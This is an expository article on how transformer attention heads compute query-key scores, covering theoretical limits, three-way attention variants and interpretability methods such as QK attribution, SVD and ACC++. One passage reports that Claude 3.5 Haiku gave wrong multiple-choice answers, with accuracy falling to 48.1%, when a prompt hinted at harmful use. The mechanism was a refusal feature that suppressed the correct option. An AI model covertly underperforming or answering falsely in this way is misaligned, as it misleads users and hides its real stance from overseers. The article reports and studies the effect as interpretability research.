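The theorem is about linear attention, which uses the scores as weights without applying softmax. One such layer can compute any function of this form exactly if the embedding dimension equals the number of types. In that case, we can give each type its own axis in the embedding space. The score between types $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is then a single entry of the QK matrix, which we can set to $f(\alpha,\beta)$. We can also choose a value matrix that maps each type $\beta$ to $w_\beta$, so the layer's output is exactly the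 sum above.

Some of these functions cannot be computed with a dimension $d$ smaller than $|S|$. The scores between all types form an $|S| \times |S|$ matrix. This matrix is the product of an $|S| \times d$ matrix and a $d \times |S|$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$. But if $f$ is 1 for identical types and 0 for different ones, the score matrix is the identity, which has rank $|S|$.

The layer needs a number of parameters proportional to $|S|^2$, however long the sequence is, because it uses the same table for every pair of positions. A linear fully connected network has separate weights for each pair, so it needs at least on the order of $L^2|S|^2$ parameters for a sequence of length $L$. With 26 letters and 100 positions, ignoring constant factors, that is 676 parameters for the attention layer and 6.76 million for the fully connected network.

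The low rank of a real head's QK matrix matters more for some tables than for others. The table for rock, paper and scissors has rank 2, and a rule such as "if looking for a fruit, attend to fruits" has rank 1. An exact test for identity among thousands of tokens has a rank in the thousands. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also give a bound for embeddings that are too small. If the value vectors need no more than $d$ dimensions, the error is at most

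$$L \cdot \sigma_{d+1} \cdot \max_\beta \lVert w_\beta \rVert$$

where $\sigma_{d+1}$ is the largest singular value of the table that doesn't fit into $d$ dimensions. For the fruit rule this is zero even if $d$ is 1. For the identity test all singular values are 1, so the bound doesn't improve until $d$ reaches $|S|$.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained linear attention on a simulation in which agents move across a grid and lose a point for every collision. The layer had to predict each agent's total, which depends on how many others are close to its row. After training with 20 agents, it made almost no errors with 2 to 40 agents. However, with one of the two embeddings they tried, the learned matrices looked nothing like the ones they had designed for the task. They differed because only the product $f(\alpha,\beta)\,w_\beta$ affects the output, so doubling $w_\beta$ and halving every $f(\alpha,\beta)$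 changes nothing. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined the score and value matrices in a suitable way, the learned and designed versions were nearly identical. In such a layer, the score matrix alone can therefore misrepresent how strongly one entity affects another.

### What softmax changes

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to ordinary heads, because softmax weights are all positive and sum to one. The rock, paper, scissors construction above fails with a softmax head because all its values are 1, so every weighted average is also 1, whatever the scores are. Changing the values doesn't help, because scissors should count for rock and against paper, but the value at "scissors" is the same for both. Two heads can do it, one attending to the opponents that the query beats and the other to those that beat it. Each head also needs a neutral position, like the marker in the counting program,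 to represent how many opponents there are, or that there are none.

Softmax also never puts all of its weight on one position. If the right position scores 10 points above all others, it gets about 96% of the weight when there are 1,000 other positions, but only 18% when there are 100,000. A head that implements a RASP program with fixed scores therefore becomes less precise as the text gets longer, even though the program itself works for any length.

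Softmax makes it easier for a head to select items that have several properties at once, because it turns sums of scores into products of weights. Suppose a head should find things that are both red and a fruit, and each property adds 5 to the score. A red apple scores 10, while a red car and a green apple score 5 each, so the red apple gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of either. Linear attention lacks this step, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu show that it may need an embedding dimension that grows exponentially with the number of properties to handle such products. They propose a variant that multiplies several score tables together.

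An attention head cannot select some combinations, such as things that are red or a fruit but not both, if the key vectors represent the two properties separately. For a given query, "red" adds a fixed amount to the score. That amount would have to be positive for a red car to score higher than a green car, but negative for a green apple to score higher than a red apple. An earlier MLP could make the selection possible by creating a feature for the combination.

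*Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models* (Zucker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, given enough samples, the best possible rate at which error falls with more data doesn't depend on the embedding dimension. The model it studies allows a nonlinear function of each score, but each pair contributes independently of the others, so it leaves out the competition between positions that softmax creates.

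### Pairs are easy and triples are hard

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study the limits of ordinary softmax attention with two tasks. The input is a sequence of $N$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$. For each position, the model must decide whether its number is part of a pair (Match2) or a triple (Match3) that adds up to a multiple of $M$:

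$$\text{Match2}(X)_i = 1 \ \text{ if there is a } j \text{ with } x_i + x_j \equiv 0 \pmod M$$

$$\text{Match3}(X)_i = 1 \ \text{ if there are } j, l \text{ with } x_i + x_j + x_l \equiv 0 \pmod M$$

With $M = 20$ and the sequence 1, 2, 17, 5, no two numbers sum to a multiple of $M$, but the first three do.

A single head with three dimensions can solve Match2. An MLP first places each number on a circle at the angle $2\pi x/M$. The head's score is then

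$$c \cos\frac{2\pi(x_i + x_j)}{M} = c\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x_i}{M}\cos\frac{2\pi x_j}{M} - \sin\frac{2\pi x_i}{M}\sin\frac{2\pi x_j}{M}\right)$$

This score is highest exactly when the two numbers match, and the right-hand side is a dot product of vectors with two entries each. The third dimension gives a blank token the same score as a perfect match. If there is no match, nearly all the weight goes to the blank token, whose value is 0. If there is a match, at least about half the weight goes to matching positions, whose value is 1, so an MLP can tell the two cases apart.

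The same trick finds an identical number if we replace the sum of the angles with their difference. Linear attention needs $M$ dimensions to test for identity exactly, but softmax only needs the right score to be the highest by a clear margin, so two dimensions are enough to pick out one of $M$ numbers. However, neighbouring points on the circle are close together, so $c$ has to be very large. For 100 different numbers in a sequence of 100, the proof uses scores of about 64,000. Extra dimensions can provide the same margin with smaller scores. The nine or ten dimensions that Lee and colleagues found for matching named objects in Llama 3.1-8B are between the extremes of two and $M$.

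For Match3, Sanford and colleagues prove that no single layer works if

$$m\,p\,H \le \frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

where $m$ is the dimension of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number, $H$ the number of heads and $c$ a constant (unrelated to the one above). This holds however powerful the MLPs before and after the attention are. The query position can compare itself with every other position, but a head never compares two key positions with each other.

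The proof turns the layer into a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a list of $n$ yes-or-no answers, and they want to know whether there is any question to which both answered yes. It is a known result that they may have to exchange at least $n$ bits to find out. Now let them write their answers into a sequence for Match3, with Alice filling one half and Bob the other. The query position holds 0. For question $i$, numbered from 2, Alice writes $i$ for yes and 1 for no, while Bob writes $M - i$ for yes and 1 for no. The 0 is then part of a triple only if both said yes to the same question. (The three positions must be different, since otherwise 0 + 0 + 0 would always count.)

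A head's output at the query position is one sum over positions divided by another. Alice and Bob can therefore each add up their own half of both sums and exchange the subtotals, which takes about $mpH \log\log N$ bits. If the layer solved Match3, its output would give them their answer, so the number of bits can't be much smaller than $n$, which is about half of $N$.

This limit is asymptotic, and it doesn't rule out much at the sizes of real models. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions, and a context of 2,048 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, $mpH$ is about 197,000, far more than $N$. The limit is much tighter for a single head, for which the product is 2,048.

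Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, prove a similar limit even for layers with infinite precision, though their proof restricts the size of the final MLP. Their result also covers function composition, which means looking something up and then using the answer for a second lookup. For example, a text says that Sam lives in Toronto and that Toronto is in Canada, and the model must answer which country Sam lives in (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026, *Poly-attention*).

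These negative results apply more directly to trained heads than the positive results do. If no weights can compute a function, then no trained head can compute it, whereas a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them.

### Adding layers or comparing three positions at once

Two layers are enough for the question about Sam. The first can bring "Toronto" to the position of the question, and the second can look up Toronto. Two layers can also solve the sequences in Sanford and colleagues' proof. One member of the triple is always 0, so the first layer can search for pairs and the second can check whether any position found one. Two layers with one head each are also enough if two of the three numbers are always next to each other, because the first layer can add the neighbours and the second can solve Match2 with the sums.

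Sanford and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no transformer can solve the full version of Match3 efficiently, even with many layers. They suspect that language rarely requires solving it. A subject, verb and object, for example, are usually close together, and a model can link two of them first and add the third later. So when a head seems to depend on three things at once, it's worth checking whether an earlier layer has already combined two of them.

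The alternative is to change the attention mechanism. Third-order attention gives a score to each query position together with a pair of key positions:

$$s_{ijl} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_a q_i[a]\, k_j[a]\, k'_l[a]$$

Softmax then distributes the weight over all pairs $(j, l)$. This lets a single five-dimensional head solve Match3. The cosine of a sum of three angles expands into four products of three factors each. These products use four dimensions, and the blank token again uses the fifth. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) uses Match3 to test three-way attention for the same reason. However, the computation grows with the cube of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes a thousand times as much computation.

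Mechanisms that need less compute build the score for three positions from comparisons between pairs of them. Kozachinskiy and colleagues introduced Strassen attention, which adds up all three comparisons within a triple and can also solve Match3. Chakrabarti and colleagues propose tree attention, which leaves out comparisons that would form a loop. The table shows what one layer of each can do when the number of heads doesn't grow with the length of the text.

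| Mechanism | Comparisons in the score | Time for $n$ tokens | Two lookups in a row | Three lookups in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $i$ with $j$ | $n^2$ | No | No |
| Third-order | $i$, $j$ and $l$ together | $n^3$ | Yes | No |
| Strassen | $i$ with $j$, $j$ with $l$, $l$ with $i$ | $n^{2.37}$ in theory | Yes | No |
| Tree | $i$ with $j$, $j$ with $l$ | $n^2$ | Yes | Yes, with a longer chain |

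Tree attention is fast because the comparison between $j$ and $l$ doesn't involve $i$. The model can compute the sum over $l$ once for each $j$ and reuse it for every query, which makes one layer act much like two. In a small experiment by Chakrabarti and colleagues, one layer of standard attention failed to learn two lookups in a row. Two standard layers learned it, and one layer of tree attention learned it in far fewer passes through the data. Tree attention took about 1.3 times as long to run as standard attention.

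*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compares trained models on Match3 and finds that standard attention consistently lags behind two methods with cubic complexity as the amount of data and the number of layers increase. This result fits the conjecture that depth alone doesn't solve the problem, but it can't confirm it, because a model may fail to learn something it could represent.

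There is some evidence that three-way comparisons help with ordinary text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained language models with one layer and one head on web text, using windows of 256 tokens. Standard attention reached a perplexity of 62.3, and a third-order version with the same number of parameters reached 51.3 (lower perplexity means better next-token prediction). However, the third-order model used much more computation, and a single-layer model has no other way to combine three tokens through attention. Their three-layer comparison didn't include third-order attention, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a deeper model.

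## Explaining a score by pairs of features

A head scores each pair of positions, and we can explain each score separately. A single score can have thousands of terms from pairs of features, most of them tiny. QK attribution sorts these terms by size on a real prompt to show which features caused the attention. Kamath and colleagues used it on several prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested most of the explanations with interventions.

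### The procedure

1. Choose a head, a query position and a key position. Kamath and colleagues start from a link between two features that they want to explain, and pick the heads that carry most of it.
2. Decompose the residual-stream vectors at both positions with a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer.
3. Compute every pair term, including those that involve a constant or an error.
4. Sort the terms by size but keep their signs, since a negative term lowers the score.
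5. Read the labels of the features in the largest terms, and put into words what the head seems to match.
6. Change those features only where the head computes its queries or keys, and measure what happens to the attention and the model's output.

The restriction in the last step matters because a feature such as "yellow" also affects the values, the MLPs and all later layers. Removing the feature from the residual stream could therefore change the output for reasons unrelated to where the head attends.

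Let $T_{ac}$ be the pair term for query-side component $a$ and key-side component $c$. The sum of all terms that involve $a$ is its marginal contribution:

$$m_a = \sum_c T_{ac}$$

If we multiply feature $a$ by $\lambda$ on the query side and hold normalisation fixed, the score changes from $s_{ij}$ to

$$s_{ij} + (\lambda - 1)\, m_a$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ lowers the score by exactly $m_a$. This drop follows arithmetically from the attribution, so measuring it can expose a programming error but can't confirm an interpretation. The attention weights also depend on the scores of other positions, so changes in the weights and in the output are informative. Even these changes don't test the label we give a direction, since removing the direction has the same effect whatever we call it.

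Tools now automate the first five steps. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, from Neuronpedia, lists the largest marginal contributions and the largest pairs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a tool that computes attributions in real time for any two positions. For the head that reads from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", the top pair is easy to interpret. It matches "'-ea' sound at the end of a line" at the query position with "line break after an 'ee' sound" at the key position.

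### Two matches in one score

When the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", two separate matches contribute to the score and the cross terms are weak. With invented numbers, the pair terms might look like this:

| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

A head that compared only one query direction with one key direction could not produce this table. Each entry would then be a query number times a key number, so multiplying the two entries on either diagonal would give the same product. Here the products are 6 and 0, which is why the weak cross terms imply a rank of at least two.

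The second match makes the head more selective. If the text also mentioned a Mary Jones and an Uncle Bob, "Jones" would score 3, "Bob" 2 and "Sue" 5. After softmax, "Sue" would have 84% of the three names' combined attention weight.

A different method also provides some evidence that heads need several dimensions for their comparisons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many units that each write in only one direction. These units performed worse when they had fewer dimensions for comparing positions, especially when they had fewer than the original heads.

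Kamath and colleagues give an attribution for the Mary Sue prompt but report no intervention on it. In their Aunt Sally test, they changed roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads at once, so the result supports this kind of match but doesn't show how much any single head contributes.

The number of pair terms that a match takes up depends on the dictionary. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) expanded scores in the same way in GPT-2 small. Its example text contains "WebM" twice, and at the second "Web" a head reads from the "M" of the first. The main pairs match a feature for "Web" at the second "Web" with a feature for "the previous token is 'Web'" at that "M". But the dictionaries contained two relevant features on each side, so what we would call one match could take up four pair terms.

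Splitting features can change how the terms rank. Suppose a match between two features contributes a single term of 4 to the score. In a dictionary that splits both features into equal halves, the match becomes four terms of 1, and an unrelated term of 2 now ranks above each of them, although the score is the same. Adding up terms with related labels before comparing them is therefore safer. Lee and colleagues avoid dictionaries and attribute scores to subspaces that they find by another method.

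Ge and colleagues also found a head that attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mostly because of a bias term. A list of only feature pairs would leave out the bias term's contribution.

### Opposites in French

Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" ("big"). Earlier work at Anthropic had found that "small" features led to "large" features on this prompt, and suggested that some heads reverse the meaning of their input. It couldn't explain why these heads become active on this prompt rather than every time "petit" ("small") appears.

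QK attribution points to "opposite" features at the query position and "adjective" features at the key position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, "grand" became much less likely, and the model instead predicted "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. Kamath and colleagues think at least two mechanisms are involved, which may be why removing one of the key-side features has less effect.

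The score only explains why the heads attend to "petit", and the OV matrix then reverses the meaning. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* finds heads in models of various sizes whose OV matrices map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". Such a head can use the same OV matrix in every context and still produce opposites only where they are wanted, as long as its scores depend on an "opposite" feature.

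### Picking the right answer

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". If we take the attention patterns as given, we can trace this answer back to "B" features at the second option, but we don't learn how the model picked that option.

The heads involved match "correct answer" features at the key position with a query feature that Luger and colleagues label "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". The query-side constant favours the same key features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose one.

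To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the key side at the tokens of option B. In other runs, they also added these features to option A or option C. They report that the model's answers supported the mechanism. Moving a feature is a stricter test than removing it, because many kinds of damage could make a model answer incorrectly, but few would make it choose a particular wrong answer.

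How the model produces the "correct answer" features is less clear. They seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error terms hide the inputs from other positions. An error term has a size but no label, so we can see that something at a position mattered but not what it was.

Kamath and colleagues chose their autoencoders partly to limit errors. With two alternative methods, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions. Their method has smaller errors, but one feature's influence on another through an MLP is no longer linear, so the parts of an explanation that pass through MLPs may apply only to the prompt being studied.

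In a follow-up, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. The model answered all of them correctly, and its answer-selecting heads again matched "correct answer" with "need a multiple-choice answer". When a statement before the question suggested the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The positive match was still present in these cases, but a refusal feature at the query position interacted negatively with "harm detection" features at the key positions. This often lowered the correct answer's score below the wrong answer's. Suppressing the refusal feature restored most of the accuracy. Looking only at the largest positive terms would have missed this negative interaction.

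The researchers found that this negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. A dictionary with thousands of features has millions of pairs, and many will be at least as extreme, so this score isn't remarkable on its own. The intervention is much better evidence. The researchers also found that error terms interacted with the refusal feature, in ways they don't fully understand yet.

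### From a match to a new feature

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads at the position of the colour word that respond to "banana", which they call concordance heads and discordance heads. They found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

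| Colour in the question | Colour–banana terms in concordance heads | Colour–banana terms in discordance heads | Feature that becomes active | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Positive | Negative | "Plausible properties of things" | Yes |
| Red | Negative | Positive | "Discordant statements" | No |

The two prompts differ clearly in which heads attend to "banana". The heads read similar features there in both prompts, including banana features and generic ones such as "nouns after descriptors". The slight differences in these features don't explain the different results.

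For one head of each group, let $A^{+}$ be the weight that the concordance head gives to "banana" and $A^{-}$ the weight that the discordance head gives to it. Together, they add roughly

$$A^{+} u + A^{-} v$$

to the vector at the colour word, where $u$ is the direction for "plausible properties of things" and $v$ the direction for "discordant statements". The OV matrices determine what the heads write if they attend to "banana", and the match between colour and fruit determines how much of it they write. In this way, a relation between variables at two positions becomes a single feature at one position. Later layers turn it into "correct answer" or "false statements about equalities", which then lead to "Yes" or "No".

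Kamath and colleagues tested this on the question about a yellow banana. They added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". This happened even with moderate changes. Since they changed only the queries, the colour must have affected the answer through the attention weights.

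Rescaling the output of a single head from either group was also enough to flip the answer. However, turning "No" into "Yes" with the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" with the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may check different aspects of a statement. A statement would then have to pass every check to count as correct, while one clear mismatch would be enough to reject it.

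The same heads also seem to check sums. When the task is to decide whether 18+5=23, the heads compare "23" with the second number, "5". A query feature for "numbers separated by an interval of 5" interacts with the "5" feature, positively in the concordance heads and negatively in the discordance heads. For 18+6=23, the signs reverse. As with the banana, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the sum. They don't describe an intervention for this case.

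A sum involves three numbers, which are hard to relate in a single layer that compares positions in pairs. But the feature at "23" presumably already depends on 18, since an interval needs two numbers. If so, an earlier layer has combined two of the three, and the concordance heads only have to compare the result with the third.

There is a way to look for such heads without a dictionary. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Anthropic explains in a note by Chris Olah why matching features lead to positive eigenvalues. If we choose a set of perpendicular directions $d_a$ of length 1 that span the residual stream, the sum of the eigenvalues is

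$$\sum_a d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_a$$

Each term measures how strongly a direction matches itself, so the sum is positive if most directions match themselves. This check combines everything the head compares, so it can't show whether the head compares colours, numbers or something else.

### Tables from the weights alone

An attribution explains one score on one prompt, and the explanation may not hold elsewhere. Luger and colleagues found an example in a head that responds to years. The model splits "1776" into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. On individual examples, the top pair matches a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head attends this way for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the individual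 attributions hadn't shown.

The alternative is to compute a table of $d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c$ from the weights alone, for every pair of features in the dictionary. The table covers pairs that nobody thought to test, but a dictionary with 16,384 features, a common size for Gemma 2 2B, gives about 268 million pairs per head.

In one head in layer 13 of that model, the strongest entries include these four:

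| Query feature | Key: conditional phrases or questions | Key: technical terms for performance metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional phrases or questions | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Technical terms for performance metrics | −0.32 | 0.32 |

Each feature attracts itself and repels the other about equally. Unlike in the Mary Sue example, the products of the two diagonals are almost the same, so rank one is enough. The head could be comparing positions along a single direction, with the two features at opposite ends. The eight strongest entries for this head form two squares of this kind, so they may describe only two comparisons.

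Other entries are harder to interpret. In another head of the same layer, one of the stronger positive pairs is "references to faces or facial features" and "various sounds and noises described in the text". We can't tell from the weights how often these features occur together, or whether the head ever uses the match.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) discusses two reasons why such tables can mislead. They ignore how strongly features activate, so a pair with a large entry may contribute little if its features are usually weak. They also ignore whether the features ever appear in the same text, and in the right order. A model might even give similar directions to query and key features that never occur together, because the overlap would do no harm. In a model without rotary position embeddings, the average contribution of a pair over many texts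 is

$$\frac{d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c}{\sqrt{d_k}} \cdot \overline{f_a(i)\, f_c(j)}$$

where the bar means the average over all pairs of positions that the causal mask allows. The weight table contains only the first factor.

The same post describes an attempt to find the pairs that matter by training a mask. The researchers first trained small dictionaries for the queries and keys in three layers of GPT-2 small, which gave about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head per layer. They trained the mask to remove as many combinations as possible while reproducing the attention patterns. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the combinations with little loss of accuracy.

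An explanation based on the ten largest terms may be correct for a prompt and still leave out most of what the head can respond to. Most of the combinations that the mask removed involved features that were never active. It also removed 80 to 90% of the combinations whose features were active. Between 25,000 and 51,000 combinations remained in each layer, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 per head. Some were easy to interpret, such as a match between months and numbers that could be the day, but many remained opaque.

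Liu and Deng look for features that play a special role in attention instead of interpreting every pair. For each query feature, they apply softmax to its scores with all key features in the dictionary. They call a query feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, the ten key features with the highest scores together receive more than 95% of the weight. A key hub is a key feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the weight from the ten query features that give it the most. This softmax is artificial because attention on a real prompt never compares all the features in the dictionary at once.

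Still, intervening on these features had the large effects described earlier. Removing a query specialist affected attention more than removing a comparison feature in 93 to 100% of cases, and removing a key hub did so in 88 to 98%. These tests confirm that the features influence attention in the head being studied, but they don't confirm each match in the table, because removing a feature removes all of its matches at once.

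Some patterns in the weights reflect the design of the model. In Gemma 2, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, just as the layers alternate between attention to nearby text and attention to the full text. Llama-3.1-8B's layers don't alternate this way, and it doesn't show the pattern. Llama's average scores are negative in almost every layer, while Gemma's are strongly positive in the middle layers. But this difference alone is weak evidence of where the heads attend, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of softmax.

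Liu and Deng also compared features that are easy to name with those that aren't. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features clearly promote a group of related output tokens, such as "cold", "chilled" and "frozen". In most layers these features have lower attention scores than the rest, and few are among the highest-scoring. The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B show the opposite pattern for features that recognise particular input tokens. In Gemma, at least, the features that most influence attention are often ones we can't label from the words they promote.

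## Finding matched directions without a feature dictionary

QK attribution needs a dictionary of features, which nobody has trained for many models. Even when a dictionary exists, it may lack a feature for what a head compares, and the match then ends up in the error terms. Two methods get the components of a score from the head itself. Singular value decomposition finds pairs of directions in the QK matrix. Contrastive covariance compares the head's query-key pairs that match in a chosen variable with pairs that don't.

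### Pairs of directions in the QK matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. For a head with 64 dimensions,

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^T, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\, (u_m \cdot x_i)\,(v_m \cdot x_j)$$

The $u_m$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors on the query side, and the $v_m$ form a similar set on the key side. The singular values $\sigma_m$ are nonnegative and listed in decreasing order. Each query direction interacts only with its own key direction, so the score has 64 terms and no cross terms, compared with 2,704 terms in the expansion with 50 active features at each position.

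A term is positive if both dot products have the same sign, so each pair of directions can match two things, one at each end. We saw this pattern in the Gemma 2 head where conditional phrases and performance metrics each attracted their own kind and repelled the other. A feature dictionary lists four strong entries for this pattern, but an SVD could describe it with one pair of directions.

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, applied this to models that treat image patches as tokens. They proposed that each $u_m$ and $v_m$ form a pair of interacting features. Many pairs were easy to interpret, such as those linking parts of the same object, or the foreground with the background. In early layers $u_m$ and $v_m$ tended to be similar, which means patches attend to patches like themselves. In most of the 16 models, the two vectors became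 less similar in later layers.

The attention patterns were mostly consistent with this. On 2,001 images showing one odd object among several similar ones, early layers attended mainly to objects of the same kind, and later layers attended more to the background and other objects. One model trained to fill in missing pixels did the opposite in its later layers, but not after further training on classification.

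### Tracing a prompt with ACC++

Franco and colleagues use singular vectors to explain attention on individual prompts in language models. Their method is called ACC++, after "attention-causal communication". Their main test is indirect object identification: after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should predict "Mary". ACC++ has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a large attention weight.
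2. Write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of the outputs of all earlier components (the embedding, the heads and the MLPs).
3. Project each of these outputs onto each $u_m$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

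A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 earlier components and 64 directions, which makes 9,216 candidates. The key side works the same way with the $v_m$, except that ACC++ removes a candidate at every key position at once, because the positions all compete in the softmax. To build a circuit for a whole prompt, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backward, repeating the procedure for each head it finds.

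The ranking in step 4 uses a method called integrated gradients. Let $c_j$ be what a candidate adds to the score of position $j$, and let $s$ be the position whose weight we want to explain. We multiply all scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, and call the resulting weights $p_j(t)$. The candidate's credit is

$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_s - \sum_j p_j(t)\, c_j\Big)\, dt$$

The bracket compares what the candidate adds at $s$ with what it adds on average, so a candidate that raises every score equally gets no credit. At $t = 0$ all $n$ positions have weight $1/n$, so the credits add up to the real weight minus $1/n$.

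In the earlier example, the red apple got a weight of 0.943 among three positions, which is 0.61 more than the uniform weight of 1/3. The "fruit" term accounts for 0.52 of this difference and the "red" term for 0.09. The threshold is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of positions $n$. With a constant of 2.5 and three positions, it is 0.83. Removing the "fruit" term lowers the weight to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the search stops and never lists "red".

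The earlier version of the method, ACC, avoided the softmax. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaced the attention weight with a linear quantity, the score of the chosen position minus the average score of the others. ACC also selected directions and components separately, so it couldn't tell which component mattered in which direction. The circuits from ACC++ are much smaller:

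| Task | Model | Connections with ACC | Connections with ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| "He" or "she" | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |

Smaller circuits are easier to read, but lowering the threshold makes them larger. Franco and colleagues chose the threshold range from the distribution of attention weights in their models and have no general rule for it. The overlap with circuits that other researchers had found was about as good as for ACC. Removing the signals changed performance on the indirect-object task more than removing random signals did, even though the residual stream hardly changed (cosine similarity with the original was close to 0.99).

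ACC++ also can't trace computation inside MLPs. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2 2B answers "Austin". According to the trace, the MLP in layer 17 adds something at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 query for geographic associations. The head then reads from "Dallas" and brings "Austin" to the final position. The trace doesn't show what made the MLP add this.

### Which signals people can read

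To label a signal, Franco and colleagues first found the direction it matches. For a query-side direction $p$, the key-side direction with the highest score is proportional to $W_{QK}^T\, p$. They took the 40 pairs of positions in a text collection that best fit the two directions and used a language model to write a short description of them. They then mixed 20 of these pairs with 20 random ones and had a model judge which pairs fit the description.

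A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the top pairs than for the random ones. This was the case for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier work with the same labelling method reported 76% for SAE features.

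This test is easy to pass, because the judge's 20 top pairs were among the 40 that the description was based on, and even a vague description can beat chance at telling them from random text. Franco and colleagues say that the measure is meant to separate signal from noise and doesn't fully capture the quality of a description. The share is also lowest in the largest of the three models.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) labeled singular vectors without starting from a prompt. They took the top three from each head in Llama 3.2-1B, including those of the OV matrix. In one head in layer 11, they labeled the second query direction "words related to celebrating cultural or religious festivals", and its key direction was about months, holidays and seasonal events. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", this head attends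 to "Halloween" and copies its meaning to "pumpkin". Setting the second singular value to zero disrupted this attention. Other directions in the same head seem to deal with location, so a name like "Halloween head" would be misleading.

Labels such as these scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on a measure where random guessing gets 0.14. Many other singular vectors scored zero, but Cho and colleagues suspect that some of these have a more abstract function that can't be described in terms of particular words. They also warn against treating high scores as evidence, because automatic labelling produces plausible descriptions of random directions too. The ablation result is therefore much more informative than the label.

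### The same head with different inputs

Because ACC++ needs only one run of the model per prompt, it can be used to compare circuits across many prompts. Franco and colleagues traced the circuits for indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the recipient comes first or second in the opening pair of names. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, which depended on the wording.

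GPT-2 small relies on the same head in layer 9 to copy the right name, whether that name comes first or second. If the sentence begins with "Jack and Kelly" and Jack then gives something away, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the layer-9 head matches on this feature. The feature can't identify the answer when it is the first name, and the labels for those prompts are more general, such as tokens that mirror an earlier element. The query-side signals for the two orders have a negative cosine similarity. A single pair of directions could produce this, with second names at one end and first names at the other, but the labels are too general to tell whether it does.

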